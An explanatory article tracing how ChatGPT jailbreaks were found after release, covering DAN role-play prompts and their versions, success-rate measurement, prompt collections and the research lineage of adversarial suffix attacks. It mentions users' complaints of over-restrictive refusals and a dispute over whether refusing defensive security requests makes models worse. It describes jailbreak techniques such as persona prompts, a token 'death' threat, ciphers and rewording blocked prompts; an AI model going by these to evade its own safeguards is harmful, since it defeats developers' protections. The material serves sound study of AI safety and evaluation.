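# How chatbot jailbreaks were found after release, and whether theory helped find more

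## What is a jailbreak, and how is its success measured?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began spreading on social media when OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. The best-known kinds are role-play prompts, which ask the model to speak as a character without rules; adversarial suffixes, often unreadable strings that a search program produces and an attacker adds to a request; and many-shot prompts, which fill a long input with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies. In 2023 researchers proposed two general explanations of why such inputs work. Whether people found jailbreaks by trial and error, by running searches or by reasoning from an explanation depends a good deal on what counts as a jailbreak and as success.

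### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one word or word fragment at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including text about committing crimes, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. To teach it to do so, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning.

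Safety training is the fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Typically, people or another AI model compare possible replies to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. When a request is harmful, they rank a refusal above a helpful answer, so the model learns to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in training. The earlier stages of training still influence the model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

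This process sets weights that make a refusal probable after some inputs and less probable after others, without anyone writing code that blocks a topic. Rewording a request can change the odds of a refusal, and a model may sometimes answer a request it usually refuses even when the wording stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, and used a second AI model to judge how specific and convincing each reply was. When they asked each request once, the judge found no useful harmful answers. When they asked each one 100 times in identical words, at an ordinary setting for randomness, it found at least one such answer for half of the requests; a rough reading by hand gave 42%. They suggest that safety training makes behaviour less probable instead of removing it, but call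 this a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be garbled text that the judge wrongly counted. A result from one small model doesn't establish how current systems behave, but it shows why a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

Developers have also changed what they train models to do. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, in which the model first learns to reason over written policies and is then trained with a reward that rises with helpfulness and falls with the severity of any unsafe content. A model trained this way may give a safe partial answer where an older one would have refused. That is probably better for users, but it makes jailbreaks harder to measure, because most measurements depend on telling refusals from answers. Many companies also run safeguard classifiers, separate models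 that check requests and replies, so getting past a chatbot's own training may no longer be enough for a jailbreak to succeed.

### The definition, and its neighbours

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack using two prompts. P is a request for something the developer trained the model to avoid; their running example asks which tools would cut down a stop sign. P′ is a modified version that the attacker submits instead. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. The researchers classified each reply as a refusal, an on-topic response, or "unclear", which covers replies that misread P′ or strayed from the topic, such as a bath bomb recipe in reply to a question about bombs.

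The definition doesn't require the answer to be accurate, because Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack got past refusal. It also excludes repetition, since an attacker who sends P a hundred times hasn't modified it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also counts changes to the system's settings, such as the randomness of its sampling.

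Prompt injection is a different problem that is easily confused with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection hostile text reaches the model through a document, a web page or the output of a tool, and diverts the model from what its user wanted. Figures for one do not apply to the other. For example, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers with ten attempts, but that figure is for prompt injection. Some researchers use the term more loosely and list "prompt injection" among jailbreak techniques when they mean instructions planted in the user's own message.

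An attacker's access to the model limits which methods they can use. With black-box access, they see only its replies. Ordinary users have this kind of access, as did Wei and colleagues, who also did not allow themselves to edit earlier messages or the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With white-box access, an attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a given reply. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

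A search that needs gradients cannot run on a closed chatbot, but the attacks it finds on another model may still work there. An attack that is built on one model and also works on another is said to transfer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a given model to do a wide range of things it would otherwise refuse. An attack can have either property without the other, so a claim that a jailbreak is "universal and transferable" needs evidence for both.

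### What a success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the refused behaviour, as judged by a stated rule. In an invented example, a tester collects 32 requests that a chatbot refuses, applies the same jailbreak to each, and gets 24 replies that contain no refusal. The attack success rate is 24/32, or 75%.

Now the tester reads the 24 replies. Ten just repeat the request or dissolve into nonsense, six are on topic but vague, and eight answer in full. If only full answers count, the success rate is 8/32, or 25%, for the same attack on the same model.

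Empty answers of this sort are common in practice. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, for an attack that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that the leading models of the time refused, each with a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour. A judge model marks whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

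score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply with nothing in it. In the invented example, if the eight full answers score 1 and the six vague ones 0.5, the average over all 32 requests is 11/32, about 34%.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT's judge against five paid raters on 1,361 replies. The judge was off by an average of about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, while a simple search for refusal phrases, which many earlier papers had used, overrated the replies by an average of 0.48. They then ran 37 jailbreaks and found that most scored well below what their inventors had reported. The models were still vulnerable, since an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have got a near-perfect score almost every time.

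Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in three ways. The figures below are averages across the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Classifier trained on human preferences | Judge model using StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
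| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Suffix from a gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translation replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search clearly misclassified those replies. The other disagreements are harder to settle because nobody labelled the replies independently, and the third judge was a different model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated.

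### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

One reason for these empty replies is that a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues tested this on a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so that its willingness to answer would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had the opposite impression, that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate, but they presented it as anecdotal.

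Harmful answers are hard to grade without expert knowledge, whether the grader is a paid rater or a judge model. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training and instructing models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbreaking the models and checking their answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only questions the jailbroken model answered, so a fall from 90% correct to 45% is a tax of one half. The tax reached 92% for an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, but it was small for many-shot prompts. A jailbreak with a small tax can still usually fail, as many-shot prompts did on biology questions, where they preserved accuracy but got past the refusal less than a fifth of the time.

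In that study, which compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, larger models did not lose less accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the reverse for Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology and science questions, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The choice of attacks may partly explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 encoded the question in a cipher, and stronger models could decode ciphers that the weaker one could not, whereas the attacks that most reduced Llama's accuracy used another model to rework the prompt. Zhu and colleagues also kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on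 the attack and the model, and it is a poor safeguard to rely on for the strongest models.

### Attempts, test sets and judges

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries, because it usually measures the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, rather than the share of all attempts that succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392.

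Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a gradient-based suffix attack on the same Llama 2 model. The paper's method had 392 tries per request, while the suffix attack had one. In their own test on a smaller Llama 2 model, requests with no jailbreak reached a success rate of 83% with 50 tries each and randomness set very high.

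They also found problems with the test requests. One widely used set includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Answering it wouldn't violate any reasonable reading of a provider's policy, so an answer is little evidence about a model's safety. Judges can also err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

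These faults affect rankings more than they affect a history of discovery. A single real answer to a request the model otherwise refuses shows that somebody found a jailbreak. Success rates matter for claims that a new attack was stronger than an old one or that it worked across many requests.

### Three questions for each discovery

Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many attacks were "being discovered and shared in a decentralized manner". They took four of their test cases from a public website where users voted on jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from outside testers in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, the British and American government AI institutes, and academic papers.

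People often confuse whether a jailbreak was found after release with whether the public found it. University researchers or a company's own staff can find a jailbreak in a chatbot that is already public, without any ordinary user being involved. Outsiders whom a developer invites to test an unreleased model can find one before release.

Jailbreaks can be found by trial, by search or by reasoning from an explanation. In trial, a person varies the wording and keeps what works. In search, an algorithm generates candidates, scores them and refines the better ones. In the third method, someone starts from a claim about why safety training fails and uses it to devise an input that nobody has yet tried. These methods are often mixed, since someone has to decide what a search should look for, and a hunch about refusal may inform that choice. Presenting an attack together with a theory of why it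 works does not show that the theory came first. Wei and colleagues note that variants of several attacks in their study, most of which they built from their own explanations, were already in public circulation.

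## How did users find role-play prompts and the DAN persona?

Users found ways around ChatGPT's refusals on the day OpenAI released it, 30 November 2022, including asking it to play a role. The best-known persona, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), appeared on Reddit about two weeks later. Its creator worked by trial and error, and other users copied the prompt, changed it and posted their own versions. Researchers at Anthropic had already described role-play as an attack about three months before ChatGPT came out.

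### The first two weeks

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, collected the first day's jailbreak attempts from Twitter in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Some users presented a forbidden request as a scene to act, a story or a poem. Others claimed to be testing the chatbot's filter, or asked for examples of how an AI ought not to answer. One user had ChatGPT suggest ways around a language model's safeguards, and its list included telling the model that it was playing an evil character. Mowshowitz noted that some attempts had failed, including one in which the user claimed to need the information for a novel, and he saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

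He also argued more generally that if a model has a capability, somebody will find a way to use it, however much its developer adjusts the outputs. That is a reason to expect jailbreaks, but not any particular kind, so nobody could have used it to work out which prompts to try.

On 4 December Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that he had already seen people call the practice "jailbreaking", which he thought differed from prompt injection. In his own attempts, he proposed an imaginary world of opposites to ChatGPT and kept the conversation going, because earlier messages affected later replies. After a while, ChatGPT began to follow the premise.

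On 14 December, midgleyc (2022) sorted the known methods into categories in the blog post *classifying chatgpt exploits*. One group, "hypothetical situations", includes two people acting in a play, a person playing a game, and an "opposite mode" in which forbidden things become good. Other groups cover gradual escalation over a conversation, changes to the form of the answer, and requests written in code, in a cipher or in misspelt French. The post lists encoded text simply as another method that people had found to work. It later became a standard example of mismatched generalization, the explanation that some inputs lie outside what safety training covered.

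DAN isn't in the catalogue, but one rule of thumb describes much of what DAN's users went on to do: when OpenAI's training breaks an exploit, try adding a technique from another category. A person can follow that rule without knowing why either technique works.

### Who wrote the first DAN prompt?

Most accounts credit the DAN prompt to a Reddit user called walkerspider. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he was a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. He began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it, and published the prompt in December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend". Users on r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum for the chatbot, were already showing one another how to make it imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl".

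In *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), Walker said that the forum was also full of deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot, and that he wanted a neutral one that ignored the restrictions. He spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt. The prompt described a character free of the usual limits on AI and had ChatGPT answer every question twice, once normally and once as DAN.

Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, instead credits u/Seabout with the first instructional guide to making a DAN, posted on 15 December 2022. But the prompt it reproduces from that guide opens with the same sentences that the Post attributes to walkerspider, so the two users were almost certainly credited with the same prompt.

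The best evidence of who used DAN first is a screenshot in Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*. In it, walkerspider asks for the date and time, and DAN answers that it is 14 December 2022, at 12:32 pm. The prompt in Know Your Meme's entry ends with the same question. The date was probably correct and supplied to ChatGPT in its system prompt. Kotaku thought that a model with no information after 2021 had made it up, but such a model would have been very unlikely to produce the day before Seabout's guide by chance. If the date was correct, walkerspider was using DAN at least a day before the guide appeared, and Seabout was passing on an existing prompt.

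This is the earliest evidence of DAN, but it isn't conclusive. A chatbot's reply is less reliable than a timestamp for dating a prompt, and someone may have used a similar prompt privately before then. But the disputed dates differ by only a day or so, and both possible originators were members of the public writing on Reddit after release.

Users had already been getting forbidden answers from ChatGPT through acting and fiction for two weeks before DAN, so Kotaku was too generous in also crediting walkerspider with discovering that a persona could free it from its restrictions. He made the trick easy to reuse. Many early examples put a single request inside a story, whereas DAN was a character users could ask any question. It also had a name, which made it easy for other people to find and copy the prompt and to number their own versions.

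### From DAN 2.0 to DAN 6.0

Users began revising DAN almost at once. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December, when u/AfSchool posted a version meant to fix problems with the original. Another user, u/sinwarrior, made version 2.5 as people noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. David Blunk, one of the DAN makers Getahun interviewed, released DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023.

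Walker told the Post that by February it was no longer enough to ask ChatGPT to "pretend" to be DAN. On 4 February u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost four for each refusal, and would "die" when they ran out. Users had no power to switch ChatGPT off, but this was the version that went viral. Vice reported that DAN 6.0 and a shorter prompt called SAM, for "Simple DAN", both appeared on 7 February. Other users kept the idea but changed the name, for example to PACO or Based. Some on r/ChatGPT had begun to suspect that OpenAI was training the model to react to the word "DAN" itself.

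Users generally assumed that a prompt stopped working because OpenAI had patched it. This is plausible, since OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly in response to feedback. A passage that Willison (2023) posted in March also describes one chatbot attacking another and OpenAI adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Neither account mentions DAN, and OpenAI declined to discuss it with the Post or Vice.

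Chance probably explains some of the reported patches. The same prompt can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next, so one user's failure was weak evidence of a patch. When many users reported at about the same time that a prompt had stopped working, a change at OpenAI was the more likely cause. In either case, users reworded the prompt until it worked again.

Reports on whether DAN 5.0 worked were more mixed than the headlines suggested. Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) described a test by the broadcaster CNBC, which got ChatGPT to write a violent haiku and other material it normally withheld. A reporter for Vice got ChatGPT to play DAN, but in that role it refused to say the worst word it knew or to reveal a government secret. The journalist Brandon Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, had the same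 experience when he asked for help stealing candy from a gas station. His impression was that Reddit commenters reported failure about twice as often as success.

These tests distinguish adopting the persona from complying with the request. ChatGPT could do the first and still refuse the second, and a change of voice alone isn't a jailbreak. Users often confused the two. In the comments under Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*, for example, one reader reported that ChatGPT now rejected the original DAN prompt. Another replied with a shorter persona and, as proof that it worked, a haiku about being a man, which ChatGPT would very likely have written without the persona.

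DAN sometimes produced forbidden content. When SessionGloomy asked for a sentence that broke OpenAI's content guidelines, DAN endorsed violence and discrimination. But much of what users shared was either made up, such as a secret society developing a virus, or opinion that ChatGPT would have hedged without the persona. The number of popular screenshots therefore reflects how entertaining DAN was more than how often it defeated safety training.

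### Role-play before ChatGPT

Anthropic's researchers had already found the same weakness in their own experimental models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes "roleplay attacks", in which a tester asks the model to play a malevolent character. In the paper's example, a tester told the model to enter a mode named after 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse, and it wrote the kind of offensive text found there. The model had been through safety training with human feedback, broadly the kind OpenAI gave ChatGPT.

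Ganguli and colleagues came across role-play attacks while informally testing the models themselves. The main part of their project was a large, organised search, for which they hired 324 crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful. The workers produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four kinds of training or prompting, and by their own ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time. According to the researchers, the released data contained no role-play attacks.

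The way the work was set up may explain part of this. The company paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting word and changing only the target. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers supplied about 80% of the attacks, so the data reflect fewer people's ideas than the number of workers suggests. Workers also had instructions to choose a topic and stick to it, which may have led them to focus on what the model might say rather than on tricks for making it say anything. Ganguli and colleagues likewise sorted the nearly 39,000 conversations by type of harm, so they could have missed a few attempts at role-play.

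The Anthropic team seems to have found role-play by trying things out rather than by reasoning from theory. They write that the attack exploits the model's helpfulness, and elsewhere in the paper they note a tension between training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless, since a model can avoid all harm by refusing everything. Together, these remarks come close to the idea of competing objectives that Wei and colleagues published in July 2023. But the paper gives the explanation alongside the attack, with no sign that the explanation came first, and the word "informally" suggests trial and error.

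In ChatGPT's first weeks, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten also warned that this kind of training would leave gaps. It compared the chatbot with an earlier experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. The training made the model less likely to write violent scenes, but people who wrote clever prompts could always get round it.

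So ordinary users seem to have discovered role-play independently, though they were not the first. Walker said his ideas came from other people's posts on Reddit, and none of the DAN makers who spoke to the press mentioned a research paper. Many people would also think of play-acting when a machine will take on any voice they ask for. After November 2022, the public added an enormous number of attempts, on a product that anyone could use, and the results were public.

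### Copy, change, post, vote

The newsletter Garbage Day, in *Elon Musk voice Concerning*, described r/ChatGPT in early 2023 as "one big crowdsourced project". Users tried a prompt that had worked for someone else, changed a few words or added a new trick if ChatGPT refused, and posted the result with screenshots. Others voted and commented. Popular prompts rose to the top of the forum, where more people saw them and used them as starting points.

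Users generated variants, scored them and kept the better ones, much like the automated searches that researchers later built, but their scoring was much looser. Reddit users could upvote a prompt because it worked, because it was funny or because it annoyed OpenAI. Voters had also tried the prompt on different requests and different days, and perhaps on different versions of ChatGPT. The votes were good enough to maintain a supply of usable prompts, but they couldn't show which part of a prompt made it effective.

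Jailbreak Chat, a website that started in early 2023, made the process more formal. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, reconstructed how it worked from archived copies. Anyone could submit a prompt, and the site posted it after a brief check. The page ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. Logged-in users could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could fall in the ranking. The entries were general-purpose prompts with a blank for the user's own request. On 9 June 2023, the most popular one told ChatGPT, falsely, that it had a special developer mode. This was also a persona prompt, with another version of ChatGPT as the character.

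Jailbreak Chat turned scattered posts into a ranked public list. Researchers, including Wei and colleagues, could work from this list, and presumably developers could too.

### What the collections contain

Three groups of researchers have since gathered these prompts on a larger scale. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and published datasets. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts by technique and also watched people write new ones. Piet and colleagues wanted dated examples to test whether jailbreak-detection software goes out of date.

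| Study | Jailbreak prompts | How the researchers selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405, out of 15,140 prompts dated December 2022 to December 2023 | Mainly by the tags and labels that users or sites had given them |
| Yu and colleagues | 448 | From forums, websites and code repositories, leaving out prompts that users had voted down |
| Piet and colleagues | 3,900, dated February to December 2023, with 19,650 harmless queries | Daily samples from Jailbreak Chat weighted by votes, plus relabelled prompts from Shen and colleagues |

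The best data on who took part come from Shen and colleagues, who found 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak prompt. Of those, 632 had shared exactly one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. These 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts but contributed about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the collection. Many people took part, but a small group of hobbyists contributed a large share, much as a small group of crowdworkers had for Anthropic.

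Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreak prompts each month until August 2023. From September, more than 75% came from prompt-sharing websites. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. That fits a process in which each user adds a new trick to a prompt that others have already extended.

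The dataset from Shen and colleagues is a poor source for dating the first DAN prompt. Its prompts from r/ChatGPT begin in February 2023, so they don't include walkerspider's December 2022 post on that forum. Its coverage of December 2022 comes from a smaller Reddit forum, two Discord servers and the website FlowGPT.

The labels may also be inaccurate. Shen and colleagues had three people independently check 400 sampled prompts, half of them tagged as jailbreaks, and the three agreed almost perfectly. This shows that they shared an idea of what a jailbreak is, which doesn't by itself make the tags right. Piet and colleagues called the labels in the same data inaccurate and relabelled prompts by hand before using them.

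Copies make discoveries hard to count. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept every version of DAN among their 448 prompts. The newest dataset, with 3,900 jailbreaks, overstates the number of inventions even more. Piet and colleagues sampled from Jailbreak Chat for each day, favouring the prompts with the most votes, and Shen and colleagues had counted only 79 prompts on the whole site, so the same favourites must recur many times. Sampling this way was a sensible way to imitate the traffic a chatbot company might see, but the resulting total is a poor measure of how often someone had a new idea.

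Shen and colleagues tried to account for copying by sorting similar prompts into groups, and found 131. That is probably closer than 1,405 to the number of distinct designs, although two groups can still share a basic trick. Yu and colleagues sorted their prompts by hand into ten patterns. They classed two of these, a defined persona and an imagined scenario, as role-play. They put three others in a separate category, in which the user asks the model to simulate an AI with higher privileges, an AI with opposite behaviour or an entirely different AI. DAN could reasonably go in either category, so the share of jailbreaks that count as role-play depends on how researchers define role-play.

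The collections record popular successes, and it is harder to judge what they leave out. Prompts that people kept private or shared only with friends never reached a public forum. The prompts that worked best may be more likely to be missing for this reason, since their owners had a reason to avoid OpenAI's attention. Failures are missing too, particularly from the 448 prompts, because Yu and colleagues dropped those with negative votes.

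The changes over time support the idea that users revised prompts gradually, with most new prompts being edited copies of earlier ones. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so the newer prompts differed from the old ones, but not by much. When they retrained a detector each week on its own guesses, with no new human labels, it kept up almost completely. Weighting by votes may make this result look better than it is, because popular old prompts keep appearing for months.

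Yu and colleagues also asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreak prompts. Participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models, and some found patterns that weren't in the researchers' scheme. This is good evidence that trial and error alone was enough to find jailbreaks at the time of the study, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available. The researchers then had an AI model repeatedly reword and test prompts that had failed, which made 729 of 766 work.

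### What the finders said they were doing

The people who made the DAN prompts described making them mainly as fun. SessionGloomy told Getahun that he wanted to see whether he could get past the filters, and how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. Blunk compared the fun to the pleasure of breaking things in computer security. Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India, told James Pero in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that he just wanted to see what would happen. SessionGloomy, who was by then promoting a later prompt called DAN Heavy, spoke of joining the ranks of DAN creators, which suggests that being one carried some status.

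Many also had complaints about ChatGPT. Walker thought OpenAI's restrictions blocked content they shouldn't, and Blunk agreed that a company should have rules but found these too tight. The user who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice that ChatGPT had political biases he wanted to expose, and that showing its failures would help programmers improve it. SessionGloomy called jailbreaking a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed. In an interview that Pero quotes, he said people jailbroke ChatGPT because the company hadn't yet worked out how to give users enough control.

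This sample is small and includes only people who wrote famous prompts and were willing to talk to reporters. Someone who wanted help with fraud was unlikely to volunteer. Pero mentions that the security firm Check Point had found would-be criminals bypassing ChatGPT's moderation to make phishing scams and malware. Their methods may have been different, and they had little reason to post them.

None of the jailbreak finders in these interviews cited a theory of why safety training fails. They had hunches about particular prompts, for example that a certain word set off a refusal, that "pretend" had stopped working, or that a longer or harsher instruction might keep the model in character. They could test a hunch in a minute, and kept it if the next reply was better.

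SessionGloomy's idea that the token game frightened ChatGPT into obeying was the closest thing to an explanation. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave the Post a simpler one, that text following a death threat is likely to show somebody giving in. If Ceze was right, SessionGloomy could have written an effective prompt while being wrong about why it worked.

It isn't clear that the token threat mattered, because DAN 5.0 also differed from the first version in other ways. Its wording was more forceful about OpenAI's rules not applying, and it left out the request for an ordinary ChatGPT answer alongside DAN's. To measure the threat's effect, someone would have had to run the prompt many times both with and without it, using the same requests and model version. Forum users didn't need to know this, because they wanted a prompt that worked and they had one, at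 least for a few days.

For DAN, at least, the prompt came more than six months before the published theory. Wei and colleagues, writing in July 2023, opened their paper by pointing to the jailbreaks that had spread on social media since ChatGPT's release. Yu and colleagues, also describing existing prompts, attributed jailbreaks to a conflict between a model's training to satisfy the user and its developer's rules, which is close to the idea of competing objectives.

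### How long did the prompts last?

Shen and colleagues tested the collected prompts on six models and found five that worked for about 95% of their test questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so individual prompts could evidently last much longer than the week between updates.

Some of their figures need careful interpretation. Success rates across the models were highest for political lobbying (86%) and legal opinions (79%), but answering a legal question is only a minor breach. One of the six models, Dolly, answered 86% of the questions without a jailbreak, so its replies are not evidence of how well the prompts worked.

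The prompts worked much less often on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, where about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. When they changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 52%. It reached 78% with 5% of the words changed and 86% with 10%. OpenAI had apparently learned to stop the familiar texts much better than the method behind them. The experiment is also the best evidence that users could revive a blocked prompt by rewording it, because the researchers compared the old and new wordings on the same system.

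There is much less evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026. Piet and colleagues published in 2025, but their prompts date from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues had successes in 2026 with nested fiction, which is related to role-play, but against small open models well behind the leading systems. Neither result shows whether a persona prompt on its own would get past a current chatbot, whose developer has had years of published examples to train on and may also run separate safeguard classifiers. Piet and colleagues point out that a company can retrain a small detector of this kind far more often than a large model.

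In June 2026 Willison (2026) posted a passage from a dispute over whether prompts that had led an AI model to find and fix security bugs were a jailbreak. The prompts had not needed an invented character. According to the passage, they bypassed nothing, because they were ordinary defensive requests and a model that refused them would be worse at protecting software.

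## Were automated suffix attacks found by public experimentation?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind, rather than public experimenters, found the automated suffix attack, which they published in July 2023. They had white-box access to open-weight models, which let them run a search that an ordinary ChatGPT user could not have run. The resulting suffixes also worked on public chatbots. The search built on a decade of work on fooling image and text classifiers. Public experimenters contributed to its objective, because they had already noticed that a chatbot that starts its reply by agreeing to a request tends to go on complying.

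### From altered pictures to triggers for text

The method descends from attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote a program to find the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. The program succeeded on every network they studied, with changes too small for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Much stronger random noise fooled the networks far less often, so people were unlikely to come across such inputs by chance.

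Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had not been used to find them. In tests on handwritten digits, the share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Attacks on chatbots would later transfer unevenly between models too.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the weakness arises because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. This explanation led to a simple, fast way of making adversarial examples. The theory clearly helped attackers, though it made a known kind of input faster to produce and did not uncover a new kind. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then described a single faint pattern that made a network mislabel most of the pictures it was added to. The same pattern also worked on other networks.

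Text is harder to attack this way because a program can brighten a pixel slightly but has to swap a word for a different one. *HotFlip* (2017) dealt with this by using gradients to estimate which single-character swap would most mislead a text classifier.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, built on that step to find short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another string made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text, and it also worked on a larger version of GPT-2 than the one used to find it. The method was close to the one used in 2023, though this wasn't a jailbreak because GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

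The next step, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), used a variant of the same search to find out what language models know, not to attack them. For one model, the best prompt it found for judging film reviews included a run of unrelated words that nobody would have thought to try. That prompt gave the right answer 91.4% of the time, against 85.2% for one the researchers had written by hand.

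### A failed attack and a prediction

By 2023 many people were jailbreaking ChatGPT by hand. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether automated search could do the same. At first this seemed not to work. They used two existing search methods to look for inputs that would make Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot trained on ChatGPT's replies, produce particular toxic words. The better method succeeded at most 8% of the time.

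The searches could have failed against Vicuna because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the searches on problems known to have solutions. They tried up to a million short inputs to GPT-2 by brute force until they found some that produced a rare word, then tested whether the searches could also find such inputs. The better search solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as much text. The searches were weak, so their failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that it was safe.

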